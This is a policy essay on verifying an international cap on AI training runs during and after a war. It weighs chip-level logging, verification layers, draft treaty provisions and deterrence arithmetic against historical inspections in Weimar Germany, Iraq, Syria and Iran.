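The penalty needed for deterrence depends heavily on the inspectors' chance of finding and proving the secret run. Under the earlier assumptions, if that chance is 90 per cent, a leader who expects secret AI to add 10 percentage points to the chance of victory must fear a penalty of about 40 to be deterred, on a scale where victory is worth 100. If the inspectors' chance is 26 per cent, the penalty has to be about 137.

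Losses can be concentrated like this even when nobody is hiding anything, because an enemy has good reason to bomb the largest training clusters. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published in Oxford in 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider states that agree to keep AI development in large data centres at known locations. A state that started to leave the agreement would put those centres at risk of attack, which would give it some reason to stay. But the same arrangement puts the evidence that postwar inspectors would need in the buildings most likely to be hit.

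In one version of Shavit's design, the chip sends each signed fingerprint to a central server that the inspectors trust and waits for a reply before it continues working. A server in a neutral country would keep the fingerprints safe whatever happened to the chips. However, the owner's computers would then depend on a foreign machine to keep running, which a government at war would hardly accept. Removing the need for a reply would end that dependence, but it would also let the chip keep running if someone cut the connection. Inspectors would still need the owner to supply the data behind the fingerprints to establish what the run was, though they could at least use the fingerprints to identify exactly which pieces were missing.

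Somebody also has to keep that data for the whole war. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, estimate that a month's storage of the data users send to a large model adds about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. At the same prices, five years would add about 1 per cent. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than expense, because the data may include medical records or classified intelligence. The paper's suggested protections include a short storage period, perhaps of days, especially if checks find no discrepancies. But sealed wartime records would have to be kept until the war ended, because nobody would have checked them before then.

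Rerunning parts of the training would also require a trusted cluster compatible with the original hardware, which Shavit warns may prove "quite challenging" to maintain. It would be even harder after several years of war, with newer chips in use and many of the old ones destroyed. To prepare for this, inspectors would have to set aside suitable machines before the war and keep them out of reach of both sides.

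### What the later designs add

Shavit's design depends heavily on the chip's own software and hardware, while the 2025 reports rely on a wider range of verification mechanisms. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst about several technical trends. For example, they assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres need monitoring too. They favour putting verification equipment around the chips as well as inside them, which would allow the scheme to cover older chips.

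Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent "layers" of verification for ordinary monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each layer to a postwar inspection.

| Layer | What it offers inspectors | Prospects after a war |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what the chip has done | Lost with the chip unless a copy exists elsewhere |
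| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Close to the chips, so one strike may destroy both |
| Sensors | Readings such as power use | Also close to the chips, and weak evidence of what a run was for |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Can outlast the building, but depend on how many people knew and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Accounts from staff under questioning | Need access to the people, some of whom may be dead or abroad |
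| National intelligence | Intercepts, agents and other secret sources | Needs no consent, but outsiders cannot easily check it |

If the layers were independent, three that each caught half of all violations would together catch seven in eight. War undermines that independence for the chips, taps and sensors because they sit in the same halls. The other three layers rely mostly on people, who may be the best evidence left. If a hundred staff knew enough to recognise a forbidden run, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of telling the inspectors, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87 per cent. In reality their decisions would be linked. The fall of the government might lead many of them to talk at once, while a victory that made the project's scientists into heroes might keep them all quiet.

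These layers are also at different stages of readiness. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with relatively little preparation but are of uncertain effectiveness. They expect determined states to be able to get round the chip-based and device-based layers until engineers have made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that rules on computing in data centres could not be verified at the time of writing, but could be after about five years of serious effort. States might therefore achieve a detection rate of nine in ten in future, but if a war began before they had built the means to do so, inspectors would rely mainly on witnesses and intelligence.

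Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four checks: that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A violator will also look for the weakest check, so the chance of detection is roughly that of the least reliable one. In wartime this would probably be the search for hidden data centres, since inspectors cannot visit suspicious buildings and both sides have other reasons to build in secret. The best protection against hidden data centres is a register of chips made before the war, which inspectors can later compare with the chips they find.

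#### Delay and certainty

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments that a treaty can space out: when the state applies the rule, when it commits itself to an account of what it did, when the other side checks that account, and when enforcement follows. They expect the inspecting side to want short gaps, while the inspected side may prefer long ones because sensitive data can stay locked away in the meantime. The sealed wartime log is an extreme case, since the state commits itself at once but the check and the enforcement wait for years.

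States co-operate in a repeated relationship when each expects the other to notice cheating and respond, and the incentive is stronger when the response comes sooner. This suggests that waiting until after a war to inspect would weaken the incentive to comply. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance each month that the relationship ends for good, a response one month away has a 99 per cent chance of still being possible, while a response three years away has about a 70 per cent chance. In a war that could destroy either government, the monthly risk might be 3 per cent, and the chance that a response is still possible after three years falls to about a third.

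In 1988 the American Secretary of State George Shultz, defending the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, testified that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Harack and colleagues quote him and ask how worried a state should be if a perfect verification system covers 80 per cent of the other side's computing hardware. They answer that it depends on why the states made the agreement. After a war, it would also depend on how the finding would be used. A strong suspicion might justify another round of interviews, but persuading neutral governments to impose sanctions on a country that has just won would require far better evidence.

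### Whether a state at war cares about appearances

Shavit treats the inspected party as what cryptographers call a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Harack and colleagues make the same assumption. It suits their purpose of designing checks that a clever cheater cannot get round. But it cannot show that inspection deters cheating, because it presupposes that exposure is worse for the cheater than compliance, which is in doubt when a government is fighting for its survival.

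A wartime government has many reasons to hide a forbidden training run. If others learned of it, the enemy might bomb the site or start a run of its own, and foreign suppliers might stop selling chips. So the government would keep the project secret and might leave the official logs looking normal, as a covert adversary would. But these are wartime concerns, and once the system has worked or the war has ended, the government may no longer mind who knows. Secrecy during the war is therefore weak evidence that the government is worried about a later inspection.

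A government that hopes for a settlement still has reason to keep a clean record, but one that expects to win outright may plan to refuse the inspectors openly. Shavit compares refusing inspection to a company refusing a financial audit, which he says would itself be "an indication of guilt". The comparison works in peacetime, when an auditor can turn to regulators and courts, but a victorious government may not care much about looking guilty.

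Shavit describes his framework as "fundamentally non-coercive". It depends on the inspected state's continuing participation and consent, and on every party's interest in a world where nobody breaks the limits. He presents this as a strength, and it is one for an agreement between wary but peaceful rivals. In a war, however, each side has already decided that some things matter more than its existing agreements with the other. States would need a further reason, such as a shared fear of a misaligned system, to expect each other to keep to the AI cap.

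### Missing records and closed doors

An obvious response to a government that destroys its own evidence is to treat missing records or refused access as a violation. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to do this. Inspectors could presume that an unco-operative state has broken the substantive rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make failure to co-operate a separate offence.

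The objection to presuming that a state without records cheated is that war also destroys honest states' records. Shavit proposes investigating whether an owner who reports a large loss of chips is lying, but he expects such losses to be rare. After a major war they might be common. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 states cheat, and that 80 per cent of the cheaters and 30 per cent of the honest states end up without records. The presumption would then condemn 16 cheaters and 24 honest states, so most of those condemned would be innocent. If only 5 per cent of honest states lost their records, it would condemn 16 cheaters and 4 honest states, and would usually be right.

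A presumption that is often wrong may still deter cheating, because it also leads inspectors to convict more of the guilty. The table again assumes an evenly balanced war and inspectors who gain access 70 per cent of the time when a state fails to win. It also assumes that the presumption raises the share of examined cheaters they convict from 26 to 95 per cent. Penalties are again measured on a scale where victory is worth 100.

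| Rule on missing records | Honest states wrongly convicted on inspection | Penalty needed if AI adds 10 points to the chance of victory | Penalty needed if AI adds 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | 0% | 137 | about 2,200 |
| Presumption of guilt | 5% | 40 | about 820 |
| Presumption of guilt | 15% | 47 | about 2,860 |
| Presumption of guilt | 30% | 62 | No penalty is enough |

When cheating would bring a modest military advantage, the presumption greatly strengthens deterrence, even if inspectors wrongly convict three in ten of the honest states they inspect. But few governments would sign a treaty that treated them so harshly. When the advantage is large, the presumption can backfire. At the highest error rate, a state that complies faces a 10.5 per cent chance of wrongful conviction, while a cheater faces only a 6.7 per cent chance of conviction because it usually wins and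 avoids inspection. A heavier penalty would then give the honest state more reason to cheat.

States can influence the error rate before a war. If every data centre kept copies of its logs at several distant sites, including one in a neutral country, honest states would seldom lose all their logs, and a complete gap would be much more suspicious. The treaty could also punish the loss of records less severely than a proven forbidden run. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list steps that begin with requests for clarification and a focused investigation, then move to more intrusive inspection, a temporary shutdown of suspect clusters and partial penalties. After a war, a state with gaps in its records could accept tighter monitoring for some years without being declared guilty.

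Refusal of access should be treated separately from missing records, because a government chooses to refuse, whereas records may be missing because the enemy burned them. Even refusal can have an innocent explanation, as the case of Iraq suggests. A fair rule might let the state propose another way to establish the same facts. Shavit, for instance, would allow owners to send their chips to a neutral site instead of letting inspectors into the data centre. A government that turned down every alternative would have a much weaker excuse.

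### What the proposals would do to a violator

These designs are much more specific about detection than about punishment. Harack and colleagues leave most forms of enforcement outside their scope, and Baker and colleagues treat penalties briefly. The best guide to what a treaty might say is the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, but they do not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon.

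The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Policing the main limit by sampling alone would take about 2,300 inspectors, with Shavit's other assumptions unchanged. The draft instead gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, but if the United States and China went to war, each would presumably expel the other's inspectors at once.

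Some of the draft treaty's provisions would help inspectors who returned later. Broken chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction, so a government would have to keep the wreckage of a bombed data centre and account for it. The draft also presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so a government that exceeded them could not excuse itself by claiming that it had only wanted a better logistics planner.

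The political arrangements fit less well. An Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which one state requests because it suspects another. The council's first members are the United States and China, and its proactive decisions need the agreement of all members. After a war between the two, either country could apparently block an inspection of itself, which is the same weakness that the veto creates in the Security Council.

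Scher and colleagues propose responding to violations first with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, countries could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. A state that discovers a training run above the limit would also have to report it, and halt it if it is still under way. These measures are meant mainly to stop a project before it succeeds. If inspectors discover a run two years after it ended, there may be nothing left to disrupt except the finished model, and its owner could have copied the weights without leaving a trace. Sanctions could still serve as punishment if states had agreed on them before the war.

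Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject voluntary registration and would have intelligence and police agencies track down existing chips. They concede that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. If existing chips remain in use, a country that decided to flout the treaty might leave others little time to stop it. They argue that strong verification and the political will to enforce it would be enough to stop rogue states. They also want chips concentrated in a limited number of facilities, which other countries could watch and, in a crisis, strike.

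This answer is reasonable in peacetime. In a war between the two leading parties, the inspectors have left and the coalition responsible for enforcement has split in two. Only the threat to strike the facilities remains, and it works during the fighting without depending on later inspection. A belligerent that relies on it will also destroy records that the inspectors need.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also restricts research, because better methods reduce the computation needed to train a capable model. This matters more in a long war. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls to a third each year. If that rate continued through a three-year war, a training run one twenty-seventh the size of the treaty's cap would produce a model as capable as a run at the cap would have produced when the war began. Scher and colleagues would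 look for forbidden research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and would treat unfamiliar methods in the code of permitted runs as evidence of it. After a war, inspectors could look for similar evidence in surviving code, though proving when and where someone had an idea is harder than counting chips.

Baker and colleagues give a longer list of possible responses to a serious violation, including sanctions, export controls, reciprocal non-compliance, the withdrawal of security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and cyber or physical attacks. They note that these would hurt both sides and so would ideally never be used. Export controls on chips are the most promising of these against a wartime violator, because they would do their damage after the war, when the country wanted to replace chips it had lost. They could also be effective against a country that had won the war.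 If the chip factories were in states outside the war, those states could agree beforehand to supply no advanced chips to any belligerent that refused inspection. The threat would be weaker if a belligerent could make enough advanced chips at home or had captured the factories during the fighting.

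## Case histories: inspectors in Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran

Inspectors have searched for forbidden tanks, nerve gas and uranium during and after several wars, but no country has yet been inspected for forbidden AI training. The searches in Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran give some idea of how often inspectors get in, how much they find, and what happens to a government they catch.

These cases are less direct evidence on deterrence. The inspectors in Germany and Iraq came mainly to make sure that a defeated country was disarming, and neither government had fought its war expecting them. Syria is closer to the wartime case because its government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and then kept fighting its civil war for another eleven years, knowing that international inspectors were investigating it.

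### Germany, 1920 to 1927

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft, submarines and chemical weapons. The victors set up three commissions, one each for the army, navy and air force, to see that Germany obeyed. Their members could travel "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. The commissions started late because the American Senate debated the treaty for months before rejecting it, and the treaty took effect only in January 1920, fourteen months after the armistice.

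The German and Iraqi histories here come from a 2018 study by Koch and colleagues. The Allies weakened their own inspectors by requiring Germany to appoint a liaison committee. The German army chose the committee's members, and a general who strongly opposed the treaty led it. Liaison officers delayed inspectors at military and industrial sites, often citing safety, and revealed nearly all surprise visits in advance. Inspections nearly stopped for most of 1923 because Germany refused to admit French and Belgian inspectors while their countries' troops occupied the Ruhr.

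Even so, the inspectors achieved a good deal. The German army destroyed almost all its tanks, armoured cars and heavy guns. Under the inspectors' supervision, the arms firm Krupp made only four types of gun in Germany. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its banned general staff, was recruiting and training volunteers, and still held too much equipment.

Most of what the inspectors in Germany missed was design work and training. From 1925, Krupp's best designers worked under a false name on eight types of artillery and a family of tanks, which they called tractors. Almost a thousand German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union. German firms also developed submarines in the Netherlands, Japan, Spain, Finland and Turkey, which the Treaty of Versailles did not clearly forbid. Koch and her co-authors judge that none of this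 had a dramatic military effect alone, but that together it laid the foundation for Hitler's rearmament. A state under an AI cap could prepare in the same way, by improving its AI training methods and placing teams abroad without starting a forbidden run, and inspectors who counted chips would find nothing wrong.

Fear did change German behaviour, but it was mainly fear of military force. In the summer of 1920, the Allies threatened to occupy German territory unless Germany shrank its army and ended compulsory service, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. A similar ultimatum worked the following year.

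The inspectors' effect is easiest to see in what happened after they left. The commissions closed at the start of 1927 with most of the known violations unresolved. Weapons research then sped up, production of banned arms began to increase, and the secret design bureau moved back to Krupp's main works in Essen. Hiding from inspectors had evidently delayed and complicated Germany's weapons work. But the inspectors' departure may not explain all of the change, because Allied troops had left the northern Rhineland a year earlier and the threat of force was fading too.

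Shortly after the First World War, the aircraft maker Tony Fokker smuggled an entire aircraft factory to the Netherlands. If he had obeyed the Treaty of Versailles, the Allies would almost certainly have closed the factory and confiscated the equipment. Koch and her co-authors think the penalty would probably have been no harsher if the Allies had caught him smuggling. The treaty was so harsh that his marginal penalty for violating it was close to zero.

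The Allies closed their inspection commissions in January 1927 even though they knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. A month earlier, the former head of government Philipp Scheidemann had described the violations at length in the German parliament, and the Allies had long known about all of them except the secret work with the Soviet Union. Many in Britain thought the treaty too harsh. France had insisted on strict enforcement until the Locarno Pact of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders. After that, France also came to prefer good relations with Germany.

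In 1937 the German navy's high command published a history of its evasions of the Treaty of Versailles, called "The Fight of the Navy Against Versailles". It became a prosecution exhibit at Nuremberg after Germany lost the Second World War. A government that no longer fears inspectors may keep very good records of what it did, but others can read them only if it is eventually defeated.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

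After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and any missile with a range of 150 kilometres or more. Economic sanctions would stay in place until it complied. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Saddam Hussein remained in power, and no foreign troops stayed in the country to support the inspectors.

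Inspectors entered Iraq within weeks of the 1991 Gulf War ceasefire. Iraq declared that April that it had no nuclear or biological weapons programme. In June, a team led by the American David Kay, acting on tips from US intelligence, took a deliberately roundabout route to a truck park and found lorries loaded with calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. The team photographed them until Iraqi guards began firing into the air. Later that year, Kay's team found documents setting out Iraq's plans for a nuclear weapon. Armed Iraqis held the inspectors in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers.

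The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material before the war but missed this programme. Inspectors with wider powers and good intelligence, working in a defeated country, proved in less than a year that it existed. This is the best evidence from the four countries that a late inspection can find what earlier ones missed.

Iraq's biological weapons programme took four years to expose, and its exposure depended on a defection apparently caused by a family quarrel. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials expected him to talk and hurried to confess first. They admitted that Iraq had made biological weapons and had a "crash program" for a nuclear bomb, which would have used research-reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Regular inspection of that fuel had not deterred Iraq from planning to take it.

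Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA in the early 1990s, later wrote that most searches without specific intelligence "would be meaningless", because leaks from the inspection teams warned the Iraqis and documents and diskettes were easy to hide. A trained model would be as easy to hide as a diskette. Intelligence or a defector exposed both the calutrons and the biological weapons, so the inspectors depended on help they could not count on. It would be risky to design a treaty on the assumption that nine in ten violations would be exposed this way.

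#### What the inspectors could not establish

By January 1999 UNSCOM had destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 Scud missiles, but it could not establish how many biological weapons Iraq had made or whether any were left. Its inspectors had left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for 70 hours because it had obstructed inspections, and no inspectors returned for four years. A new commission went in with the IAEA in November 2002, with an invasion looming, and found Iraq more co-operative than before but still far from open. The inspectors left again in March 2003, two days before the invasion.

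American-led investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme and destroyed his undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. UN inspectors could not confirm this at the time because Iraq had destroyed the weapons without witnesses and had hidden or destroyed many of the records. Iraq got rid of some records on missile propellant because they would have revealed that it made its own oxidizer, and inspectors who noticed the gap suspected that it was hiding missiles.

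In twelve years, nobody managed to prove that Iraq's weapons were gone. The Iraqi case shows the danger of presuming guilt from missing records. The presumption was wrong on the most important question, whether Iraq still had the weapons, and it contributed to a war. But it was not foolish, because Iraq had lied repeatedly and had breached the Security Council's terms by destroying the weapons in secret.

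Iraq is also the strongest sign that inspection, backed by penalties, can change a government's behavior. Koch and her co-authors treat Saddam's order to destroy most of the weapons as evidence that sanctions worked for a time. Inspectors were searching the country when he gave the order, so fear of discovery probably played a part. But he kept the scientists, the key documents and some dual-use equipment, and the investigators found that he meant to rebuild once sanctions ended. A government that feared inspection of its AI work could likewise delete the forbidden model but keep the data, the code and the people who knew how to train it again. Inspectors would then find less, and the state could have the model again within months.

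A smaller piece of evidence is a decision Iraq made before the fighting. In October 1990, while Iraqi troops were occupying Kuwait, a foreigner offered Iraq a nuclear weapon design and help in making the material for it. Unofficial sources identify him as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. Iraq later told the IAEA that it had turned him down because of the risk of exposure, and the agency found nothing to contradict this. But Iraq was under investigation and had a strong motive to say this, and it may have feared exposure to foreign spies rather than to inspectors.

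The sanctions on Iraq, meanwhile, weakened over time. Iraq's imports fell from $7.6 billion in 1990 to about $1 billion a year in the first half of the 1990s, but by 2000 they had reached $13.7 billion, well above the level before sanctions. A UN programme had let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, and the government exploited it with help from states that were supposed to enforce the sanctions. Russia and France wanted to do business with Iraq again. A leader who had watched this would expect the penalty to shrink from year to year, whereas the model of the leader's choice represents it as a single number.

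### Syria, 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the international ban, in 2013. According to AP (2026), it did so to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has since said it has reason to believe there were about 100 more.

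A joint OPCW and UN mission to destroy Syria's declared chemical arsenal ended in 2014. Critics criticized the mission because chemical attacks continued, according to JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Koch and colleagues list a sarin attack in April 2017 and another major chemical attack a year later. Assad's government denied using chemical weapons, but the OPCW found evidence that it had used them repeatedly.

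Syria is the closest of the four cases to a test of the wartime question, and deterrence largely failed there. Assad's government was fighting for survival when it broke a ban on chemical weapons that it had accepted, even though it knew inspectors doubted its declaration. The threat of air strikes had led it to give up a declared stockpile in 2013, but the threat of a later finding against it did not stop it from keeping an undeclared one and using it. The case does not prove that inspection had no effect, because nobody knows how many more attacks the government would have ordered if no inspectors had been watching.

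Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to destroy whatever remained of his chemical weapons. In May 2026, the OPCW reported that its inspectors had reached several high-priority undeclared sites that month and found dozens of bombs and rockets. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026) relays Syria's more precise account, which lists 54 aerial bombs like those used at Latamneh in 2017, 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used in Eastern Ghouta in 2013, and materials for making sarin.

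The sites were around Hama, Homs and Latakia, former strongholds of the old government. The experts also found thousands of pages of documents about the programme, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Syrien* (2026). Cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* reported that Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, said the finds confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information about the programme's extent.

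In September, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. On 24 November, Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, commended Syria's co-operation, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Ibrahim writes for the Syrian state news agency, which has an interest in reporting such praise, but the OPCW's confirmation of the finds and of the bombs' destruction is also evidence of co-operation.

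The physical evidence therefore outlasted a long civil war and more than a decade of concealment. Inspectors gained access to it because the government that had hidden it fell and the new government benefited from exposing it. The case offers less support for deterrence, since Assad had already lost power and fled to Russia before the inspectors reached the sites. His subordinates have faced the consequences instead. JNS reported that Syrian authorities have detained 18 suspects, including several former major generals, and that at least four of them were already under American, European or British sanctions. These arrests give an engineer ordered to run a forbidden training job more reason to fear punishment than they give a president.

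### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, a war interrupted inspections that were already under way, much as a war would under an AI cap. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and the visit never happened. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or condition, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026).

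Israel struck Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined in, bombing the main nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran then passed a law suspending co-operation with the agency. In the following months, inspectors saw some undamaged facilities, as Radio Farda's *آژانس* reported in November 2025, but none of the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, and the same sites were attacked again. In September inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station.

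The IAEA last measured Iran's enriched uranium on the day the bombing started. Iran then had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which could supply up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows where it is now. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance in September 2026, its first such referral of the country in twenty years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In a confidential report that reached journalists on 13 November, the agency proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return.

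Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until Iran's conditions had been met and the war had definitively ended, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He added that the agency probably wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked.

Both parts of his answer matter for an AI agreement. A clause that lets inspectors back "when the war ends" lets the inspected state claim, perhaps for years, that the war has not ended. A better clause would set a deadline that runs from a ceasefire and let a neutral body decide when the ceasefire had begun. Gharibabadi's suspicion would be harder to deal with. Inspectors at a bombed data centre, as at any bombed site, would learn what the bombs missed, and a country that expects more strikes would have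 a legitimate reason to keep that secret.

Iran maintains that it has met its obligations and wants nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly says that the IAEA's inability to verify the stockpile is a failure of oversight, not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. The absence of visible rebuilding is equally hard to interpret. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council on 28 October that since June 2025 it had seen no work to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities. Fear of another air strike would explain this at least as well as fear of inspectors, and Grossi was speaking only of sites the agency knows about.

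The inspectors at least measured the uranium before the war, so they know how much is missing and can demand an account of all of it. An AI inspectorate could have a similar baseline for chips if states registered them in peacetime, but not for a model trained after the inspectors left.

### The 2018 study and its selection problem

Koch and colleagues wrote their study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute generally sceptical of arms control. Their four cases are all historical, and nobody now disputes that violations took place.

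| Case | Period | Main enforcers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany under Versailles | 1919–1935 | Britain and France | Hitler renounced the limits and suffered no penalty for it |
| The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | 1983–1993 | United States | Moscow admitted the breach and dismantled the radar |
| Iraq | 1991–2003 | UN Security Council | Invasion |
| North Korea | 1992–2009 | United States, regional powers and the Security Council | Unresolved, with two nuclear tests by 2009 |

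Each case history covers the same twelve questions. The first five concern the violator and the agreement: what kind of government it was, what it hoped to gain and expected to suffer, whether it had signed willingly, what weaknesses in the agreement it could exploit, and how easily it could hide the forbidden work or buy it abroad. The sixth is how blatant and serious the violation looked. The next three concern the response: who responded, what they tried, and whether mixing rewards with penalties worked better than using either alone. The last three are how the violator resisted, whether one side cared more than the other, and why deterrence failed.

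In these cases, deterrence failed every time, and only the Soviet case ended both peacefully and in compliance. Fear of detection had "some deterrent effect" in Weimar Germany and Iraq, but this was mostly partial compliance after inspectors had caught the violators. Governments were more likely to break agreements they had been forced to accept. The threat of occupation or attack was often the strongest inducement to comply, but bombing Iraq in 1998 made matters worse. Agreements between two states were generally easier to enforce than agreements among many, because large coalitions disagreed about what to demand.

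The acknowledged skew in the sample is a serious problem, because all four cases are governments that cheated. Suppose a hundred governments wanted to break an arms agreement and fear of inspectors stopped seventy of them. A researcher who picked four cases from the remaining thirty would find that deterrence failed every time, and would find the same if inspectors had stopped nobody. The study's four cases therefore cannot show whether inspections deterred many governments or none.

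Koch and her co-authors reply that arms control agreements that nobody has ever violated are rare. That is true but does not settle the matter, because an agreement counts as violated if a single member cheats, even if dozens of others comply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as violated because of a handful of states.

The same flaw affects their finding that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat, which they could show only by also counting the authoritarian governments that complied. Their findings about changes within one country are more reliable. German rearmament sped up after the inspectors left, and Iraq became more open to inspectors when it faced invasion. Studying only violators would not create these changes, although other things that changed at the same time may have contributed to them.

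They recommend giving inspectors armed military escorts with permission to use force, which they write is perhaps the most effective approach. This might have worked in Iraq in 1991, but it is hard to imagine either the United States or China admitting foreign soldiers to its military data centres if it still had its nuclear weapons after the war. Great powers would find it easier to adopt their advice to decide in advance how to respond to likely violations.

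### Would China treat an AI agreement as Germany treated Versailles?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply this history directly to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the same institute published in July 2026. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it in China. They call this "the same dynamic" as Germany's treatment of Versailles and the Soviet Union's treatment of nuclear agreements. They recommend that Washington abandon the idea of a treaty and deny China and its allies advanced chips as broadly as possible.

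The German history supports part of this. Inspectors with almost unlimited formal powers failed to stop a determined government from preparing to rearm. The Allies knew about many of the violations and did little, which is Dodge and Hochberg's main point about Versailles. Civilian cover also worked. Krupp used tractors as cover, and the airline Lufthansa, founded in 1926, provided cover for training military pilots. Civilian AI work would offer even better cover, because the same chips and much of the same software serve commercial and military purposes.

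But Germany had lost a war, and the Allies wrote the treaty without it, rejected most of the changes it asked for, and threatened to invade if it didn't sign. Most Germans regarded the result as illegitimate. The limits also applied only to Germany, so France didn't have to restrain itself in return. China would negotiate an AI agreement as an equal and could refuse to sign. It would admit inspectors to its data centres in return for inspections of American ones, and would gain some protection from a dangerous American system. If Koch and colleagues are right that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept, then Versailles is a poor guide to how China would treat an agreement it had chosen.

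The German example also fits badly with the claim that governments under the rule of law keep their treaties. Germany was a parliamentary democracy until 1933, and it was already violating the Treaty of Versailles. The army ran the violations, senior civilian ministers knew of many and supported them, and the violations continued after a politician revealed them in parliament. If Weimar Germany is the precedent, it is a reason to verify American compliance as carefully as Chinese compliance.

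None of this shows that China would comply. Dodge and Hochberg's Soviet comparison is a closer parallel, because Moscow entered its agreements willingly and still broke one by building the Krasnoyarsk radar. They also point to China's record on trade agreements. But their claim about Beijing's intentions is a prediction, and they cite no evidence that China plans to cheat on AI.

Their preferred policy would also have a drawback that they do not discuss. The threat to withhold advanced chips after a war would not deter a country that is already cut off from them whatever it does. The threat would add almost no penalty for that country, just as Fokker faced almost no added penalty.

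Versailles is a better guide to the aftermath of a war than to a peacetime treaty. If China or the United States lost a war over Taiwan without being invaded, and the winner insisted on inspecting only the loser's AI work, the loser would still have an intact government, a resentful public and every reason to appoint a liaison committee. Its officials would give inspectors the minimum and wait for the winner's allies to lose interest, which took about seven years in Germany. Records would be most useful early on, before the loser had time to get rid of them.

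### Nobody has inspected a victor

All four countries were weaker than the states that wanted the inspections. Britain and France had beaten Germany, and a coalition led by the United States had beaten Iraq. Syria let inspectors in under threat of air strikes, and gave them what they wanted only after its government had fallen. Iran has lost much of its nuclear industry to bombing by two stronger opponents, and is still keeping inspectors out. None of these cases involves a great power that won a war and then opened its own laboratories to the side it had defeated or anyone acting for it.

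There is also no case of two equal powers inspecting each other after a draw, the situation in which the earlier reasoning suggested postwar inspection had its best chance. The assumed 70% chance that inspectors get into a country that has failed to win the war therefore has little support. It may be about right for defeated states if obstructed access counts as access, but these histories provide no basis for estimating the chance for an undefeated power with nuclear weapons.

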